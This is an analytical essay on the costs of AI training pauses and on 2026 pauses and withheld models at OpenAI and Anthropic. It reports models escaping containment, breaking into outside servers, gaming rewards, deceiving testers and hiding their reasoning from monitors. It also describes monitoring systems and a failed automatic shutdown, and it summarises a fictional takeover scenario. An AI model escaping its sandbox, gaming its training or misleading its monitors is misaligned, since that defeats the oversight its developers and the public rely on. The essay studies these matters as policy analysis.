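| Halt for six weeks, chips idle | −1.3 | +6.7 | +1.4 | +6.8 | +7.4 |
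| Finish, then neither sell nor use | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Finish, then use only internally | −1.0 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.7 | +1.3 |

The last two columns differ by $0.6 billion in every row except the first because of the sunk compute. It doesn't change the ranking of the choices still open, but it rules out "never start" and makes finishing look better compared with giving up. Releasing Heron is worth $4.7 billion to Northgate before the experiments, $8.7 billion after them, $9.3 billion at week 12, and $9.7 billion at the end of the run. The largest increase comes before the run starts, and the last 40% of training adds very little. Northgate would therefore be nearly as tempted to resume a halted Heron as to release a finished one, which affects how far anyone should trust a promise to do neither.

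The six-week halt costs Northgate $1.6 billion if the chips are put to other work and $1.9 billion if they sit idle. Idle chips therefore account for only $0.3 billion of the higher figure, and nearly all the rest is the loss of Heron's six best weeks of sales. The freed chips would have to earn more than six times their rent to offset the full cost of the halt.

Other pauses of the same length cost less. If Northgate finishes Heron on time, uses it internally and delays only the release by six weeks, it loses $1.3 billion. If it releases Heron on time but makes its own researchers wait six weeks to use it, it loses about $0.3 billion. The wait costs little here because Heron makes researchers only modestly more productive, which may not stay true. If Heron doubled their productivity, internal use would be worth $8.9 billion by the same method, more than all the sales, and the six-week wait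 would cost $1.5 billion.

Finishing Heron and then never using or selling it is the only choice at week 12 that loses money compared with scrapping the run. A developer certain of that outcome would be unlikely to pay for the last eight weeks. But Northgate would still earn about $3.6 billion from sales if it released Heron six months late, so a one-in-nine chance of doing so would cover the remaining $400 million. Internal use alone would cover that cost four times over.

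The rate of decline is the least certain input, but it has little effect on the cost of a short delay. If the rate were 6% a week instead of 3%, Heron would be worth only $4 billion in sales, and a six-week delay would cost $1.2 billion instead of $1.3 billion. That loss is 31% of Heron's value instead of 17%, but in dollars it stays close to six weeks of early sales. If every rival also halted for those six weeks, however, Heron would lose no value, and its sales would only start later.

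The example leaves out customers who switch to a rival and don't return, and any delay to Heron's successor. Valuing research at the price of extra compute probably understates it, since extra compute takes more than a year to arrive and one improvement helps to produce the next. The example also omits the benefits of pausing, which is meant to avoid an accident or a theft that could cost Northgate or others far more than $1.6 billion.

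### Do managers really ignore sunk costs?

One objection is that managers defend projects because they have already spent money on them. A manager who has put $600 million into Heron may refuse to stop for that reason alone.

There is good evidence that people in general are more willing to continue a project when they have already spent money on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave students a scenario much like a training run. The students imagined running a company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85% would have spent the last $1 million to finish. When other students were asked about spending $1 million on the same plane with no earlier investment, only about 17% agreed. The remaining cost and the prospects were the same, so the difference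 came from the money already spent. However, the students were spending imaginary money and had no jobs at risk.

Marius Guenzel's *In Too Deep*, published in 2025, tested for the effect in real companies. It used mergers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares, so market swings after signing changed the final price for reasons unrelated to the acquired business. Buyers that happened to pay more were less likely to sell the business later, and the rate of later sales was 8% to 9% lower at the upper quartile of these accidental costs than at the lower quartile. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office. This may be relevant to AI, because the people who approved the runs at OpenAI and Anthropic still lead those companies. But selling a subsidiary is a slow decision about an old purchase, and neither study looked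 at AI developers.

Some decisions that look like the sunk cost fallacy are reasonable. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, 2010) argues that past spending can carry information about how a project is going, that people who abandon projects may damage their reputation, and that money already spent leaves less for alternatives. A developer that scraps a training run may find it harder to persuade investors to pay for the next one, and this future cost belongs in the decision.

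In the Heron example, the bias would make little difference to the main choices. Finishing and releasing is worth $9.3 billion more than scrapping the run, so a rational manager and one fixated on the lost $600 million would both finish it. A six-week halt should not trigger the bias much either, because the checkpoint survives and the manager does not have to admit wasting anything. The bias matters when the options are close in value. After a halt of ten months or more, for instance, a fresh run might be cheaper than resuming the old one, and a manager attached to the checkpoint might resume it anyway.

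A developer's refusal to stop a training run is not enough evidence that it is honouring sunk costs, because low remaining costs and high expected revenue would produce the same refusal. A better test would compare two runs with the same remaining cost and prospects, one of which had used chips on expensive short-term contracts and the other chips on cheap long-term ones. If managers protected the expensive run more, the money already spent would be the likely reason. Only the developers have the records to make that comparison.

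## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can't see those records, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published some accounts of when and why they stopped work for safety reasons. Between July and November 2026 they paused training, or research that training depends on, at least five times.

| Pause | What stopped | Trigger | Length | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
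| OpenAI, July | Research inference that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face breach | Weeks, varying by workload | In part by early August, in detail on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | RL on models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Hugging Face breach and the hacking ability of a new model | Two weeks for the RL, unknown for the largest run | 18 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL tasks and some hacking tests | Unauthorised actions during security tests | Several weeks | 31 August |
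| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its strongest models | Unauthorised internet access by a model in training | Six to eleven days | 25 September |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | None | At least six weeks | 30 November |

### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the company's models got into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs involved the same day. It also halted the riskier research inference, locked away the research model and delayed its frontier RL runs. Research that needed neither code execution nor internet tools could continue, and the company's products kept working normally.

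OpenAI cleared workloads one at a time, so the halt had no single end date. A limited way to run code came back fairly quickly, but on 26 August, more than five weeks after the breach came to light, some research workloads were still "slowly resuming".

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not seem to have required this halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached its "Critical" threshold. In July OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the level below.

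The halt could have come much sooner. An OpenAI team saw early signs of the behaviour in late May, and the company concedes that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

The public learned of the slowdown gradually. OpenAI engineers told the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The company described the halt to research inference in its 18 August statement.

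### The August slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

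On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest planned run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved well. Some Astra training also continued under the stricter controls, but many other Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

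The framework can explain the restrictions on Astra, but probably not the start of the RL pause. Axios described the slowdown on Astra as required by the framework. OpenAI's statement on 18 August, however, referred to the two-week RL pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman gave the broader reason that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. Pressure from staff may also have contributed. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers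 would have left the company without a pause.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the promise it had just acted on was about to change.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. By that measure, the two-week length of the RL pause is not very informative. The hold on the largest run is closer to what she described, because OpenAI tied it to evidence of alignment and set no date. However, OpenAI did not publish a test that outsiders could use to judge when it had enough evidence.

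### The continuing cost of monitoring

The RL pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI intends to keep the monitoring it expanded in the same period. Before the breach, it monitored its staff's use of frontier models and many of its frontier RL runs, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

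Detectors now check every piece of text such a model generates and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff can therefore stop one run without halting everything else.

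OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. That is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored inference takes up a third of a company's R&D compute, monitoring adds about 7% to the compute needed for the same research, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to scale back all its R&D work by about 6%. Under Tadepalli's formula, this would slow software progress by about 3%, or roughly ten days of progress a year.

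The one-third share is a guess, but the comparison matters to a developer choosing between monitoring and a pause. A year of monitoring may well slow research more than a two-week pause in part of its RL training. But monitoring can catch a problem that no one had thought to pause for, which makes the slowdown easier to justify.

### The September halt

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in a training run reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it decided in the following days to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

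That wording leaves some doubt about how much training stopped. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, the halt covered RL tasks in which models use tools, but not pretraining, which doesn't need them. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* fits this narrower reading, since its account of the restart mentions RL and internal use of the top models but not pretraining. On either reading, OpenAI could continue work on less capable models.

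OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, compared with about a week for the Hugging Face breach, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

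OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned a new run with better alignment training instead, giving up the compute it had spent on the first. The size of the first run is not public, so the loss may have been small. Still, the decision is evidence against the idea that developers will always protect compute they have already spent. Starting over may be better than continuing from a checkpoint that has learned undesirable behavior, even if finishing the old run would cost little.

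The public learned of the wider halt on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. Condon's headline linked the pause to those incidents, but TechSpot found that OpenAI's own report linked the pause to the event of 20 September. OpenAI also told the public to expect more pauses as AI develops.

OpenAI justified the halt by pointing to a false assumption in its safety case, the argument that the run was safe. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Neither IANS nor TechSpot reports a capability rating for the model, so it is unclear whether the framework's promise to pause at the Critical threshold applied.

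Training could restart only after OpenAI had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The halt lasted six to eleven days, depending on when the wider pause began. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and a corrected version has since been released.

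OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think that training was still on hold. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the restart in some detail but doesn't mention the largest planned RL run, which OpenAI had put on hold in August. That run was for a future model, not Astra. It was still on hold on 26 August, and TechSpot mentioned the hold a month later without reporting that OpenAI had lifted it. The hold may have been OpenAI's longest pause of the year, and there is no clear public account of whether or how it ended.

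### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in late July and early August that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company then paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk RL environments, each of which consists of a practice task, the tools the model may use and the scoring method.

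Anthropic's pause was narrower than a halt to RL because the company could still train its unreleased models on lower-risk tasks. It also continued to release models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described the pause as smaller than OpenAI's but said there was no reason to delay Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably finished training some time before.

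By the time Anthropic told the public, most of its RL had resumed, with a new detector that could block a model's attempts to escape its environment. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until staff could review them manually, and others until the detector was improved.

The announcement surprised people because two weeks earlier, on 14 August, Anthropic had maintained that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. If "several weeks" means at least three, the RL pause had begun by about 10 August, so some of Anthropic's RL was already on hold when it made that statement. The statement and the pause are compatible in a narrow sense, because the pause covered some environments, not a whole model, but a reader of the statement would not have guessed that any training had stopped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses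 some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed the explicit references to pausing in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company told Axios that it had paused some environments to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems.

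Some evidence suggests that the choice of which RL tasks to pause can matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own RL environments that were known to reward cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This supports pausing flawed environments while training continues on others. It doesn't show that Anthropic paused the right environments in August, because the company chose them for being high-risk and not specifically for rewarding cheating.

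Anthropic's post also described two earlier interventions. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and resumed from an older checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. The freeze gave engineers time to fix the environments, but freezing changes does not by itself stop a model from training on the remaining environments.

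The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had some pretraining and RL researchers work on safeguards. These moves were part of a security drive that began in early April, although news reports in September presented them alongside the RL pause. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before the incidents came to light. The cost of the drive is therefore separate from the cost of the August pause.

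### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining from November to January. He stressed that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, he explains that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

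This was a training pause, although Amodei would not call it one. The same essay describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He favours slowing down enough to develop it safely.

During the delay, Anthropic continued its other research and could still run RL on its existing models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period. Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from its framework nine months earlier, so that promise cannot have required the delay. The delay was still in progress in early December.

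Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How substantial the delay was depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have started. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and was about to spend the time and compute on later training anyway. If so, the delay would have set Anthropic back little, because it normally has gaps between pretraining runs. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick.

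That reply is somewhat persuasive, since many Anthropic employees had signed the letter on pacing and would know the original schedule. But the length of the delay depends on the planned start date, which Anthropic has not published. The dates of its last derisking runs and its internal chip bookings would help establish that date. Without them, "at least six weeks" is best read as Anthropic's own estimate.

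A third commenter suggested that Anthropic would now lose less ground to competitors from the delay. OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its safety problems in the autumn, and Chinese companies were finding it harder to copy American models. This is a guess about Anthropic's motives, but it fits the expectation that a developer is hurt less by pausing when its rivals are held up too.

### What the pauses have in common

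The four pauses before November were at least partly reactions to something that had gone wrong, which made them easier to justify and to end. An engineer who finds a hole in the network can close it, test the repair and restart the run. The length of each pause therefore reflected the time needed for repairs, not the time needed to understand why the models had behaved as they did. OpenAI spent August strengthening its research environments, but a model got out of one in September. The August work made the incident quicker to detect but didn't prevent it.

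The pauses were also partial. OpenAI's September halt came closest to a full stop, but it applied only to the company's most capable models. None of the five pauses took an existing product off the market, so the companies kept earning revenue while part of their research stopped. Most of the pauses whose length is known were short. In the Heron example, a two-week halt with the chips redirected would cost Northgate about $0.6 billion, roughly a third of the cost of a six-week halt. Neither company has published the cost of its pauses, although OpenAI mentioned "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

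The public usually heard about a pause late. OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause when it was apparently already over, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of the work had resumed. OpenAI's September halt was a partial exception, announced within five days of the incident while the halt was still in force. A company may reasonably delay disclosure to avoid advertising a weakness before fixing it. But if the public learns of a pause only after it ends, there is no public pressure on the company to complete it.

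The five cases are also only the ones the companies chose to describe. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later, as a detail in a post about something else, and there may have been others like it. A company has more reason to publicise a pause that makes it look careful than one it abandoned early under commercial pressure, so the disclosed pauses may make developers' behaviour look better than it is.

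Anthropic's November delay differs from the other pauses because no incident prompted it, and Anthropic gave a minimum length and announced it while it was under way. It also affected pretraining, whereas the earlier pauses mostly affected RL and testing. If Anthropic starts the run in January as planned, the delay will have lasted the announced minimum, but outsiders would still need to know what had improved in the meantime.

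## Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

Besides pausing training on unfinished models, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld finished models from the public through much of 2026, and in several cases their own staff were using them. Developers had held models back before. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. But the models of 2026 can do a good deal of the work of building their successors, which GPT-4 could not, so what a developer does with a model before releasing it now matters more.

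### What the developers did with the models they withheld

The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026, according to Lifland's *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and test results, but it did not intend to release the model to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking skills too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead opened a limited release, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

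On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a "Mythos-class" model that it considered safe for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that questions on some risky topics go to a weaker model, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

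Anthropic's staff had access to a model of this class 15 weeks before the public did, and the first Glasswing partners had access nine weeks before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei put the delay at four months when he defended the company's record in October.

Anthropic's August risk report covered "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic said that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Model 2 was therefore not under a release pause in the usual sense, because no release was planned. That distinction makes little difference to concerns about what a company can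 do with a model that nobody outside it can use.

Less is public about OpenAI's withheld models. The company locked away the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

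That decision concerned the release, so OpenAI's staff may have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. The September halt covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, so it probably restricted this one for a few days. Outsiders can only guess whether staff used the model after that.

The timing and scope of Anthropic's autumn hold are also unclear. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, which filter harmful requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. He named no model and gave no dates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a general release on 9 November, so the hold probably began after that, unless Anthropic exempted this upgrade.

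Press reports added to the confusion by conflating the hold with the six-week delay in pretraining. CyberScoop reported that the six weeks applied to a model's release and its use by employees. Nolan (2026) described a delay in training under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

| Model | Reason for withholding it | Use inside the company | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
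| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | From 24 February | Limited release from April, similar model on sale from 9 June |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Exploratory, never meant for sale | Heavy, including coding and data generation | None planned as of August |
| OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face breach | Never meant for sale | Testing, then locked away | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Unknown | Release shelved, later model on sale in November |
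| Anthropic's models held in autumn | Inadequate misuse classifiers | Limited for one frontier model, which may or may not be among them | No general release |

How much a release pause can help depends on why the developer withheld the model. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders might use it to break into computers, and keeping it from them directly addresses that risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users and exceeded its instructions. That behavior is also a problem for OpenAI's own engineers when they use the model, so the release decision dealt with only part of the danger.

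### What internal use is worth

OpenAI has published the most concrete figures on how much research its AI systems can do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year.

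The 46% is hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to give agents. If they keep the tasks they expect agents to fail at for themselves, the figure overstates what agents could do across all the research. If they now give agents harder tasks than they did in March, the rise understates how much the agents improved. Customers may also be able to buy some of the same help, so the figures don't isolate the advantage of a model that nobody else has.

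The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR, which Anthropic let in as an outside assessor in October, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling software progress with the same compute takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. If METR and Tadepalli mean roughly the same thing by progress, AI may already speed up Anthropic's progress more than tripling its research staff would.

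But METR's figure compares AI help with no AI help. A developer that withholds a new model still has all its old ones, so using the new model adds only its improvement over the best of those. Northgate's Heron, for instance, made research labour 20% more productive than the previous model had. Seven successive improvements of that size would make research labour about 3.6 times as productive, so METR's large total is compatible with a modest gain from any one model.

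The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best it sells. It depends on both how long the developer holds a model back and how much better that model is. In its risk report, Anthropic rated the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 as smaller than the earlier step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company's gap was therefore probably wider in the spring, when customers had only Opus models, than in August, when they could buy Fable 5.

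The gap also widens when progress speeds up, even if the delay stays the same. If models improve twice as fast, holding one back for 15 weeks leaves the public as far behind as 30 weeks would have before. By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. One of them, a research version of Claude, had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

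### Lifland's case against delaying release alone

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks such gaps may make the world less safe. He tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use. He is mainly concerned with two similar disasters, in which an AI seizes power either for goals that no human shares or on behalf of one person or a small group.

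Others had already warned about internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing a model just before release comes too late to deal with theft, misuse by insiders or the model's own actions inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate its own research without anyone outside noticing. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), addressed similar risks. Lifland went further, arguing that delaying release, a common safety measure, might do harm.

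He argues that once an AI automates research, its own goals determine those of the models it builds. He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, his group's fictional scenario. In late 2027, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates its company's research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders soon defer to Agent-5. In 2030, one of its descendants kills off humanity, long after the time to intervene has passed.

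In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. By his account in late November, though, AI could not yet build its successor without human intervention. While engineers still choose the designs and check the results, a flawed model can't simply pass its goals on, but it can still influence its successor in smaller ways. The most direct of these seems to be generating data, because the next model may train on whatever the current one writes. A slight bias spread over millions of examples is probably harder to notice than a bad line of code.

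The next step of the argument is that a model influences its successor inside the company, before any release. The evidence from 2026 supports this well. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos for 15 weeks before customers had anything similar, and staff used Model 2 heavily although no release was planned. This step doesn't depend on AI doing all the research. A release date doesn't affect whatever influence a model has on its successor unless the developer also makes its researchers wait to use the model.

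A release pause alone therefore doesn't stop the step that worries Lifland most. Lifland doubts that a policy of never releasing a model capable of taking over would work. The model might appear safe in every test, or outmanoeuvre the people arguing against its release. It might escape the company's computers, or someone might steal its weights and publish them. Even without any of this, a superhuman model would be so useful that competition would push companies and governments towards release.

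Lifland's reasons are strong for an AI that can already outwit its developers, but they apply less to the models that companies withheld in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April, and neither the model's resistance nor a rival forced the company to release it. A developer may therefore be able to use release pauses well for some time before these reasons apply in full. It is hard to know when that time has run out, particularly as Anthropic conceded in its risk report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

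Lifland also lists what the public loses when a company withholds a strong model. People who use such a model learn what AI can do and can react to it. Outside researchers can study it, power is spread among more people, and some applications could help society reason and coordinate better. He guesses that a limited release gives up most of these benefits. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which contributes to the lack of an effective response.

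Publishing information about a withheld model should reduce this loss, and outsiders learned a great deal from Anthropic's 244-page system card about a model they could not use. But system cards depend heavily on tests, and if the tests stop detecting improvements, a system card becomes a poorer substitute for letting many people try the model. This supports Lifland's view.

### Misuse, rivals and a head start for defenders

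One of the main objections to Lifland's view is that public release gives access to people who might use a model for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. He thinks the risk of a catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low, and would tentatively have released Mythos soon after training. He agrees that delaying the release of the first models with a non-negligible risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term.

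He is less sure about the following one to five years. Releasing models in small steps helps people discover the risks and lets a wider range of defenders prepare. If a developer holds back for a long time and then releases a much stronger model, the release may take everyone by surprise. He also thinks the answer may differ by field, because biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous requests hampers defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity.

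The best argument for how Anthropic handled Mythos is that it gave defenders early access. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Glasswing's explicit goal was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent models, and Anthropic reports that the models have helped partners secure critically important software. Open-weight models are about 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, so a head start of a few months could be useful if the partners use it to fix vulnerabilities.

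Lifland considers a permanent version of this strategy, in which developers always keep their internal models well ahead of their public ones so that defenders stay ahead. He concedes that it might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term. However, it would be costly and require discipline, and a later jump in public capabilities could do more harm because society would be less ready for it.

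The Fable and Mythos pairing gave the public most of the model's abilities but limited certain hacking skills to approved defenders. This suggests a way around part of the dilemma, because a developer that can separate those skills from the rest doesn't have to choose between public understanding and protection against hackers. But the arrangement depends on the classifiers. Anthropic imposed its autumn hold because it judged them inadequate for more capable models, so the compromise that worked in June may not work for every later model.

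Release also helps competitors. They can use a public model for their own research or train on its output, which shortens the time until powerful AI arrives and reduces the leader's advantage. Lifland calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, though he guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A developer can try to block the use of its model for frontier AI research, which he says Anthropic has begun to do. Such use seems harder to detect than a request to write malware, because a competitor's engineer may ask for ordinary-looking code.

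The importance of this effect depends on who the competitors are. Someone who fears one company gaining too much power may welcome rivals catching up. Someone who thinks the leading company is more careful than its followers, or who wants a long American lead to allow time for safety work, will see it as a serious loss. Spreading a model widely eases one of Lifland's two fears by reducing concentration of power, but worsens the other by speeding up the race that could produce a misaligned AI.

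A release pause may also be a step towards stricter measures. A company that gets used to withholding models and explaining why might later find it easier to limit its own use of them. Lifland thinks this is very possible and asks only that people who support release pauses for this reason admit it, at least to themselves.

Events at Anthropic fit this pattern but don't prove it. In the spring, the company withheld Mythos from the public while its staff used it, and by November it was also limiting internal use. But the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's own security incidents happened in between, and in his September essay Amodei gave the breach and AI's growing role in AI research as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. These seem more likely to have led to the internal limits than the experience of delaying Mythos.

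### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

In November, employees of both companies were discussing whether to make the separation permanent. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, found that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models internal, which would still let companies offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics without giving out the models. Others questioned whether to train new models at all.

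The reasons for their alarm also apply inside a company. Mills describes models that learn in reinforcement learning to game their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety measures. The most advanced internal models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Both behaviors make tests less trustworthy, and an engineer who gives such a model access to the company's code relies on those tests as much as a customer would.

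Anthropic made much the same point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reject the idea of selling nothing new, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A stricter reading of its reply would also count against heavy internal use of a model such as Model 2, unless the company could show that its internal safeguards were adequate.

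Keeping models internal permanently would also affect a developer's incentives. Northgate had a strong reason to release Heron eventually, because sales were worth far more to it than internal use. But a company whose model doubled its researchers' productivity might gain more from internal use. It might then have little interest in ever releasing the model, and might describe withholding it as caution. Research gains don't directly bring in money for chips, however, and a company with tens of billions of dollars due each year would still need something to sell.

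### Limits on internal use

Anthropic announced two internal-use limits in November, aimed at different dangers. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that staff could make only restricted use of one new frontier model while the company tested it further and improved its monitoring. The restriction protects the company's own systems, and anything they connect to, from a model that misbehaves. Amodei did not say which model it was, what staff could still do with it, or how long the delay would last.

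The other limit is an experimental waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wording doesn't restrict other uses, including safety research.

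Several parts of the rule need interpretation. RL has no natural end, so Anthropic decides when a model's training is over and the 14 days begin. A late checkpoint could be nearly as good as the finished model, and the wording doesn't clearly cover its use before training ends. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Some work is hard to classify. If Northgate adopted the same rule, an engineer who asked Heron to speed up the software that runs on all the company's chips would be helping both customers and the next training run. Northgate could also have Heron write training examples for Heron's successor and call this production work.

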